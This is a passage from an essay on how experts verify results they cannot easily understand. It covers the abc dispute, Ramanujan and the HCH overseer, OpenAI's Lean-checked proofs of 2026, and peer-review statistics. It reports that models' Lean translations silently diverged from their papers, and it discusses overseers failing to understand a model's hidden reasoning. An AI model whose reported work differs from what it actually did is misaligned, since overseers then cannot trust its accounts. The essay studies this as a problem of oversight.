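Both Mochizuki and a group of outside mathematicians have turned to Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mochizuki wants to use it mainly for communication. He considers the logic of the disputed part simple and thinks a Lean version would protect it from misreading. By April 2026 his group had written skeletal code for the last portion of the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, but he said it was not ready for public release.

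The outside effort is Project LANA, which began preparing in 2023. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026), the project's core members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the formalization of a difficult theorem of Scholze's, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's in Kyoto. In July 2026 the project suspended judgment on whether Mochizuki had proved the abc conjecture. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They could not yet tell whether the proof had a gap or they had not understood it deeply enough.

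Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026) treats this as confirming what Scholze and Stix had said, since LANA got stuck at the same point and nobody could supply the missing argument. A commenter there disagreed, quoting LANA's report, in which LANA argues that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix found does not by itself defeat Mochizuki's strategy. LANA instead reduces the dispute to one compatibility condition, which it calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove. Woit, who describes his opinion as non-expert, replied that this left the situation where it had been in 2018.

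They disagree less than it seems. LANA's analysis weakens the claim that the proof cannot be repaired, but it does not provide a proof. A judge asked whether Mochizuki's argument is valid should say that nobody outside his circle has been able to show that it is. The dispute reveals very little about whether the abc conjecture is true.

Formalization may not end the dispute either. In a comment on Woit's earlier post, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that a complete Lean proof would settle the main question, but if an attempt failed, Mochizuki could blame the people who tried or the limits of Lean. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture could show that he has no proof, and Chow doubts that anybody expects such a disproof.

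Heegner's proof had also gone unaccepted for 14 years when Stark solved the class number problem, so the length of the dispute is weak evidence against Mochizuki. The amount of scrutiny is much stronger evidence. Hardly anyone tried to repair Heegner's argument, and the specialists who did soon succeeded. Specialists have worked on Mochizuki's for years, some of them in long discussions with him, and still cannot justify the same step. Another commenter on Woit's blog says that over a decade he has pointed out about eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers, and that the authors usually conceded within days and spent a couple of months trying to fix the problem.

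### Checking a result, understanding it and finding it

In a well-known story, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes his explanation: he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

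Checking the answer takes a minute. If the house is number *x* on a street of *n* houses, the condition simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. House 204 on a street of 288 houses fits, because both sides equal 41,616.

Understanding why a continued fraction helps takes longer. The condition can take the form

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

so the fraction (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 produces its best approximations: 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle. For example, 17/12 gives house 6 on a street of 8, and 577/408 gives house 204 on a street of 288.

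A student can learn all this in an afternoon and still have no idea how to see it the moment someone reads out the puzzle. Computers also let people check a result without understanding it. For example, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes a Lean proof of about 17 million lines as too much for any human to digest.

### Could a tree of ordinary reasoners know what Ramanujan knew?

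The LessWrong post uses Ramanujan to test an idealized overseer called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with the same machine. The person in effect consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on. Iterated amplification tries to approximate HCH.

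A commenter describes how such a tree might prove a conjecture. The person at the top thinks of three smaller results that would be enough to prove it and gives each to a copy, who divides it again until the pieces are easy. This makes every step explicit and so easier to check. But someone still has to think of the three smaller results, and doing so may be the real discovery.

Christiano hoped that HCH could "epistemically dominate" the models it oversees, which roughly means knowing anything a model could reasonably be said to know. Otherwise a model might act on knowledge its overseer lacks. The LessWrong post asks whether HCH could do this for an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. It accepts that breaking reasoning into explicit steps is enough to verify his results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But it finds no reason to think those steps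 would reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and concedes that HCH may not need to reproduce them.

Christiano is more optimistic about what large trees can do. Asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask the level below ten questions, he guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said this was hard to know and most people were less hopeful. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million years of work. The questioner objected that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, and some of what he learned was probably hard to pass on in an answer to a question. Christiano gave no worked example of what the people in the tree would do.

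A reply to the LessWrong post suggests that HCH might not need Ramanujan's intuition, because it could work out how the theorem prover operates and then reason in the same way. But reverse-engineering a computation can mean untangling an opaque algorithm and developing new theory to explain why it works. That could take far more effort than running the computation, and the ratio could get worse as the computation grows. Suppose a prover finds a theorem in *N* steps, understanding how it did so takes *N*² steps, and the overseer can carry out 100*N* steps. For a run of a million steps, the overseer would need a trillion steps but could carry out only 100 million.

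Another commenter, answering that reply, suggests a weaker standard, under which the overseer treats any computation it cannot understand within its budget as problematic. This would protect against hidden reasoning but would also reject a Ramanujan-like prover whose theorems were correct. Hardy never understood how Ramanujan found his formulas, but he didn't need to, because he could ask for a proof of each one. An overseer can likewise ask for a proof of a theorem. But a model's hunch about which problem to work on next comes with no proof, so the overseer would have to understand the hunch, trust the model's track record, or wait for results.

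## The AI proofs of autumn 2026: certified by computer, hard for experts to understand

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians and physicists long proofs of famous conjectures, but hardly anyone could understand the proofs. For most of them, a computer had already checked a version written in Lean. The readers were weaker overseers in a strict sense, since their fields had worked on the same problems for decades without solving them.

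### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem that uses them, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. Lean also reports whether the author has added an axiom or used the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. If it finds neither, a reader can be sure that the theorem follows as written, apart from the small risk of a bug in the kernel.

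Lean cannot tell whether the theorem as written is the one its author announced. People have to do this statement check, and it is easy to get wrong. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are arbitrarily large pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved it. A careless author might formalize it as follows:

∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ q − p ≤ 2

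This seems to say that for every *n* there are two different primes above *n* that are at most 2 apart, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. For *n* = 10, the primes *p* = 23 and *q* = 11 satisfy the statement, because 11 − 23 counts as 0. Any two different primes above *n* satisfy it if *p* is the larger, so the theorem requires only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, and the author could then announce a solution to the twin prime conjecture. Adding the condition *p* < *q* repairs the statement.

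In research mathematics, the trouble is more likely to be in the definitions. In *New Member*, a post on a Lean discussion forum, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem with no gaps and no added axioms. He worked outside academia and based the proof on his own axiomatic framework. His final theorem is that certain objects exist and satisfy a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". In Lean, this name means whatever the author defined it to mean, so a reader has to read its definition, and every definition it depends on, to learn whether it describes the theory physicists use.

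Checking a theorem's statement can still be far easier than reading its proof, because the reader needs only the statement and the definitions it uses. The twin prime conjecture can be stated in one line, even if a proof would take a million lines. How much this helps depends on whether the field already agrees on the definitions.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a 166-page paper

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always continue to. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. A and B are the claims that the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts, and C and D are the claims that it can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed.

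On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model. In the model's example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and the hard part was making them cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The result leaves open whether a fluid can break down this way without an outside force.

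OpenAI started on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the prize problems. It gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and producing some 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, found it remarkable that the formal proof came out alongside the paper, because writing one had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

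The day after the announcement, the newsletter The Rundown AI noted that independent experts had not yet established whether the proof was right. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still struggling to read the 166-page paper, but NPR found few who thought the proof was wrong, mainly because of the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree, on that basis, that the proof was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also cites the Lean check as the reason for mathematicians' confidence.

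The result was also less surprising than its fame suggests. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of breaking the equations with a carefully chosen force, according to Howlett (2026) in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using that method on a related problem and are in dispute with OpenAI over credit. The judges therefore did not have to accept an unfamiliar method or a conclusion they thought impossible.

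But they learned little from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to another. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he said his own results, also produced with AI and published in a hurry, were not very well written either.

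An expert may now accept a result before reading it. OpenAI had earlier sent the computer scientist Henry Yuen a proof in quantum information theory that settled a question he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he had been too busy to look at the text but presumed it was correct, partly because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization". By contrast, mathematicians who had not read Heegner's paper closely presumed it was wrong.

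### The checked proof and the published paper

Lean's check of a proof does not verify the paper that comes with it, though readers may assume it does. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 6, 2026) shows this by comparing parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code.

They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model found the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. This proved the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

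The same thing can happen in any project that counts a translation as successful once Lean accepts it. A model revises its code until it compiles, and may repair a bad step or replace a good one in the process. Lean cannot compare the result with the original argument.

In OpenAI's paper, one discrepancy is in a bound on a function on a two-dimensional torus, a square whose opposite edges join. An operation *N* differentiates the function in a fixed direction, and the proof needs to undo it. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest size of *F* and its derivatives up to order *m*. The paper and the Lean code have these bounds, where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on *m*:

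Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it requires bounds on five extra derivatives, while the paper requires four. The paper's claim is easy to check by splitting *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the strength of each wave falls at least as fast as |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Undoing *N* raises the power of |*k*| by at most one, and taking *m* derivatives raises it by *m* more, which leaves |*k*|⁻³. About *r* frequencies lie at distance *r* from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = *r*⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a slightly wasteful estimate that leaves |*k*|⁻⁴, so it needs another derivative. The paper's bound looks right, but Lean did not certify it.

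The second, larger discrepancy is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper's bound on an integral involving the pressure depends only on the local size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The two bounds are proved by different methods and, according to the study, are hard to compare.

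Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof does not use the paper's versions. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In practice, the discrepancies harm readers who want to learn from the paper. A mathematician who borrows one of its lemmas has to check it as carefully as a lemma in any other new manuscript.

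Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on the answer to an undecidable question. As with Wentworth's halting programs, the result is about handling every possible text, and people can still compare one paper with one Lean file. The team did so with help from GPT-6 Astra, which identified each discrepancy in little more than three minutes once they had told it which lemma or bound to examine. They describe checking the two proofs by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

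### Yang–Mills: five physicists and a theorem that was slightly too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces and makes extremely accurate predictions. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four-dimensional space-time and that this theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

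OpenAI announced on October 26 that a model had proved the theory's existence. According to the announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes on Woit's blog, the model produced the written proof on September 9 and the Lean version took until October 16. OpenAI released neither. It had asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form a committee to assess the work and present it to other scientists. He chose Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). Woit complained that Jaffe, a founder of the Clay Institute, was the only one of the five with expertise in rigorous constructions of this kind.

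The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and the committee wanted to be sure it was correct before releasing it. Many mathematicians objected to the secrecy. In September, OpenAI had set up a group to advise it on mathematical results, and that group called for the proof's immediate release.

In its second statement, on November 3, the committee reported that it was comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with the written proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). It did not try to check the proof line by line. On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes the committee's remark about the 1,147-page text: "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

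Checking the statement was harder for Yang–Mills than for a theorem about primes because there was no agreed list of properties that identify the theory. Physicists usually start from an approximation on a grid of points, then make the grid finer and larger. A commenter on Woit's blog explained that this process might produce some other quantum theory, such as a disguised version of one in which particles never interact. An author who claims to have constructed Yang–Mills theory has to rule this out, and the commenter had never seen a standard list of tests for doing so.

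In its fourth statement, on November 25, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

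This is good evidence that judging can be much easier than discovering when a computer checks validity. Within about two weeks of the announcement, five people had reached a verdict on a million lines of code that accompanied a text they did not fully understand. But they needed unusual expertise to see that the theorem was too weak and to decide what would make it strong enough. A less expert panel could have confirmed that the code compiled, found the theorem plausible and accepted the announcement too early.

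On November 25 the committee also released the rest of OpenAI's material, including the long written proof, and marked each item as unassessed. Its members still thought a short delay for checking was valuable, because it let them publish a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that the physics community should set such a policy, and that until it had discussed the question, they would not delay releases. Readers therefore received some proofs before any expert had vouched for them, with notes on the problems the committee already knew about.

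### Does the result solve the existence half of the prize problem?

Peter Woit accepts that OpenAI has produced some kind of existence proof, but argues that the prize problem specifically excludes this kind. In the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Edward Witten do not accept existence by compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations approach a limit, but not which limit or whether there is only one. For example, the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay within fixed bounds, so some selection of them must converge, but one selection converges to 0 and another to 1. Jaffe and Witten make an exception if the author uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. Woit says that OpenAI has not proved the mass gap or anything comparable.

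OpenAI's paper supports part of his case. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that it proved neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. The committee's tests check something else, whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory at all. Even if OpenAI's construction passes them, it meets the prize description only if the properties OpenAI did establish are enough for the exception.

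Witten rated the result's importance more highly, telling Mint that it was a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof builds on a program that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, and Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

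Woit and Witten can both be right, because a result can be a milestone without being half of the prize problem. The announcement's further claim to a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles, looks weaker. Woit points out that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. The committee's notes on this part are still highly incomplete, so his objection is more informative for now.

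### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Kakeya conjecture

OpenAI announced two other results on October 26. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the logical-formula problem used earlier to illustrate NP. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* greater than 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. The constant can be less than 2, and computer scientists had long known methods that need only about 1.3ⁿ steps instead of trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

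A subexponential algorithm would eventually take fewer steps than *c*ⁿ for every such constant. For example, 2^√*n* is subexponential, and for 10,000 variables it is about 10³⁰ steps, while even 1.01ⁿ is about 10⁴³. But 10³⁰ steps is still far too many for any computer, so a disproof of ETH need not produce a useful program. It also would not show that P equals NP, since 2^√*n* grows faster than any polynomial.

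Webtekno's *OpenAI, 3 Büyük Bilimsel Keşif Yaptığını Açıkladı* describes the claimed algorithm as one that counts exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula, which is more than 3-SAT requires. Here too the Lean proof differs from the paper: according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, it establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time, but still one strong enough to refute ETH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people must also check that the formal statement matches OpenAI's claim.

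Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH about 25 years ago, are organizing an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports their first reactions. Paturi was surprised, and Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning, because he thinks the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the review was unfinished on November 7.

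None of the three reviewers dismissed the claim, although two of them had built careers on the hypothesis it contradicts. Planck, Jeffreys and many ulcer specialists had been much quicker to doubt claims that contradicted accepted ideas. Three interviews are a small sample, and the result may still turn out to be wrong. But the reviewers could check a public proof with a Lean version, so they had less need to rely on the claim's plausibility. Anthropic announced a disproof on the same day, so they have a second argument to examine.

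The other result concerns the Kakeya conjecture. In a plane, a needle can turn to point in every direction inside a region of arbitrarily small area. In *n* dimensions, a set can contain a unit segment in every direction and still have zero volume, but the conjecture says its fractal dimension must be *n*. Mathematicians had proved this for two and three dimensions, and Webtekno reports that Hong Wang received a Fields Medal a few months earlier for the three-dimensional case. OpenAI claims to have proved it in every dimension.

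The model's claimed proof of Kakeya goes through a stronger statement about how waves spread out, Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which would also imply another well-known problem, Stein's restriction conjecture. A serious error in the main argument could therefore undermine all three results. OpenAI appointed outside experts to guide the work on ETH and on Yang–Mills, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. For Kakeya it simply published the model's output, and in early November mathematicians were only beginning to work out what it meant.

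### Four questions about four results

The answers differ between the results, and for some of them experts have not finished checking.

| Result | Is the argument valid? | Is the claim true? | Is it what was announced? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Lean accepts the formal proof, but this does not certify the paper | Almost certainly, for a fluid with an outside force | Yes, for statement C of the official problem | Yes, though mathematicians have so far learned little from it |
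| Yang–Mills existence | Lean accepts the formal proof | Very probably, for the existence theorem the committee tested | The committee says it is Yang–Mills theory; Woit says it is not the existence half of the prize problem | Witten calls it a milestone with little effect on working physicists |
| Disproof of ETH | Lean accepts a proof with a slightly weaker time limit; experts are reviewing it | Probably, if the formal statement is right | The weaker limit would still refute ETH | Yes, because hundreds of studies rely on ETH |
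| Kakeya in all dimensions | Experts are still reading it | Unsettled; earlier proofs cover two and three dimensions | OpenAI claims the full conjecture, which experts have yet to confirm | Yes, if correct |

These results mostly tested whether people can recognize a proof, rather than a new concept. In every case, human researchers had already posed the question, and most had spent decades explaining why it was important. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala makes a similar point in Head Topics. For Yang–Mills, he says, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. Choosing the right physical principles for a theory of quantum gravity is different, because nobody has written down what a solution must satisfy.

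Light quanta and continental drift answered questions that no one had yet stated precisely. Without an official problem description to compare them with, critics argued partly about what a good answer would look like. The Yang–Mills committee faced a little of the same question when it decided which properties a construction needs to count as Yang–Mills theory, but its members could draw on decades of work with the theory.

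The number of AI proofs makes it harder to notice valuable ideas in them beyond the results themselves. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results in October, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt. Experts can sort such results by how famous the problem is, but they would then miss a useful new definition or technique deep inside the proof of a minor result, because no existing question would lead them to look for it.

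## What measurements of peer review show

The cases so far are ones that somebody found worth writing about, so they cannot show how often competent judges go wrong. Records of peer review come closer, because some institutions have kept the verdicts on work they rejected as well as work they accepted. Journals and funding agencies usually ask a few researchers in the same field to assess a paper or project before they accept it. Most of these reviewers could have done similar work themselves, so they are not weaker overseers, but like an overseer, they spend hours judging something that took months.

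### Lists of rejected Nobel Prize work

Juan Miguel Campanario, a Spanish researcher, collected Nobel laureates' accounts of how other scientists had received their discoveries. In 2009 he described 19 laureates whose prize-winning discoveries had met resistance from the scientific community, and 24 whose papers on such discoveries had met resistance from journal editors or referees. By then more than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine, so the 24 are less than 5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because many laureates never wrote about their referees, but the list is not enough to estimate it.

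The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, by contrast, told Campanario that he had met "reasonable skepticism, but nothing daunting" (*resistance to scientific discovery*, 2004). *Nature* and *Science* had turned him down on fairly unimportant matters, but no specialist journal ever had. He thought it helped that other laboratories could easily repeat his work.

Campanario's list, like Dixon's count of highly cited medical papers, starts from successes, so it lacks the numbers needed to measure how well reviewers recognize breakthroughs or to judge whether they should be more lenient. The first requires knowing how many breakthroughs reviewers accept as well as how many they reject. The second also requires knowing how many of the other papers they reject deserve rejection.

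### What happened to rejected papers

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *The Lancet*, the *British Medical Journal* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2003 and 2004, and counted citations to the 808 that were eventually published somewhere. On the whole, the journals judged well. Papers with lower reviewer scores received fewer citations, and among the rejected papers, those that editors turned down without review received fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

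This is weaker evidence against peer review than it sounds. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that the journals accepted only 6.2 percent of submissions, so choosing at random would still have given them about a 40 percent chance of rejecting all 14. Only published papers collect citations, so a fairer acceptance rate is about 62 in 808, or 7.7 percent, which lowers the chance to about one in three. The post concludes that the study contains no evidence that journals are more likely to reject highly cited work.

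Journals are supposed to do better than random choice. If each of the 14 papers had had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, the journals would have rejected all of them less than 2 percent of the time. This calculation is rough, because the researchers picked out the top 14 after seeing the data, and a general medical journal may turn down excellent work that suits a specialist journal better. Still, the result is evidence that the journals were not very good at spotting the most influential papers, though it does not show a bias against them.

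Other studies also find that journals are right on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers accepted by the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations, compared with 13.7 for papers it rejected that other journals later published. But there were many exceptions. More than half of the rejected papers later published elsewhere appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and 38 percent of that group received more citations than the first journal's own articles from the same year.

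Rejection might itself reduce a paper's citations, if the paper ends up in a journal that fewer people read. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing each rejected paper with others in the journal that finally published it. Rejected papers received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper there. Reviewers and editors can therefore recognize weaker work. But these are averages, so reviewers could still misjudge the few papers that matter most.

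### Grant panels and the penalty for novelty

Reviewers of grant proposals have a harder task, since nobody has done the work yet. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Review panels had given each proposal a percentile score, with lower scores being better. Li and Agha compared proposals from the same year and field, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, degrees and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications on average.

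The scores predicted rare successes slightly better than ordinary ones. Li and Agha estimate that a grant scored 10 points worse produced about 16 percent fewer papers in the top 5 percent by citations, and about 22 percent fewer in the top 0.1 percent. This is good evidence that expert panels notice something about a proposal that the applicant's record doesn't reveal. But the study covers only funded grants, so it cannot show what the panels missed among the proposals they rejected.

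Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. The more productive of two grants had the better score only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of proposals and let a lottery decide among them.

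The two analyses are compatible. The average effect Li and Agha found is real, but grants with the same score vary greatly in what they produce. Removing the weaker proposals also reduces any correlation, much as height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public. Fang's narrower group is still more relevant to a panel that can fund only a small share of proposals, because the panel has to choose among the good ones.

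Neither analysis measures how panels treat unusual ideas. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured this by randomly assigning evaluators to research proposals at a leading university. Without random assignment, administrators might send the strangest proposals to the most sympathetic reviewers, or to the harshest. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

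The second penalty may arise because specialists see more flaws in work they know well. If so, less expert judges would be more generous without being more accurate. The study measured scores and not how well the research would have gone, so it does not show that either penalty was a mistake. Highly novel proposals may fail more often, in which case a panel that wants reliable results would be right to mark them down.

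### Novel papers and later influence

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported in 2017 that novel papers, meaning those that draw on unusual combinations of earlier work, tend to collect citations slowly but are more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run. A study that counts citations after three years would underrate these papers, and could make the reviewers who rejected them look right.

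Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured changes of direction instead of citation totals. The study covers 36,113 papers that researchers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes reviewers' scores public even for papers it rejects. From the citations among these papers, a program calculates two lists of numbers for each one, *p* for the work it builds on and *f* for the work that builds on it. The disruptiveness score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

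*Δ* = 1 − (*f* · *p*) / (|*f*| |*p*|)

A high score on this measure means that later research went in a different direction from earlier research. Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with the measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average on it.

A correlation of zero could mean that reviewers cannot recognize disruptive work, but it could also result from a poor measure of disruption. Huang's measure puts one prize-winning paper on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at only the 26th percentile, because the papers that followed it stayed close to the papers before it. The measure also covers only 62 percent of submissions. It identifies the most cited papers well, but this is weak support for the measure, because Huang calculated both disruption and citation counts from the same records. The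 study is therefore better evidence that reviewers' scores miss something than that they miss breakthroughs.

Huang also had a small language model rate each paper's disruptive potential from its title and abstract. Its ratings were slightly worse than chance at picking out the most cited 2 percent, so the model did not make up for what the reviewers missed.

Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analyzed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions to find what correlates with acceptance. Papers were more likely to be accepted if they had clearer writing and well-balanced figures, if their authors submitted early, and if reviewers who disagreed resolved their disagreement. These correlations don't show that clarity itself helps, since careful researchers may simply write more clearly. But a reviewer who relies on clarity would have marked down Heegner's proof, which was correct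 but unclear.

### Two committees and the same papers

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, as evidence that judging research is easier than producing it. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet he says review committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 percent of the time on the papers good enough for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two honors. He acknowledges that the process is noisy and that getting into NeurIPS is not the same as advancing science.

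His figures match a 2021 experiment by the conference's organizers, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The organizers sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees without telling either about the other. The table shows the results for 882 papers. The numbers in parentheses are the results expected if each committee had accepted as many papers as it did, but chosen them at random.

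| | Second committee accepts | Second committee does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 (46) | 107 (160) |
| **First committee does not accept** | 96 (149) | 580 (527) |

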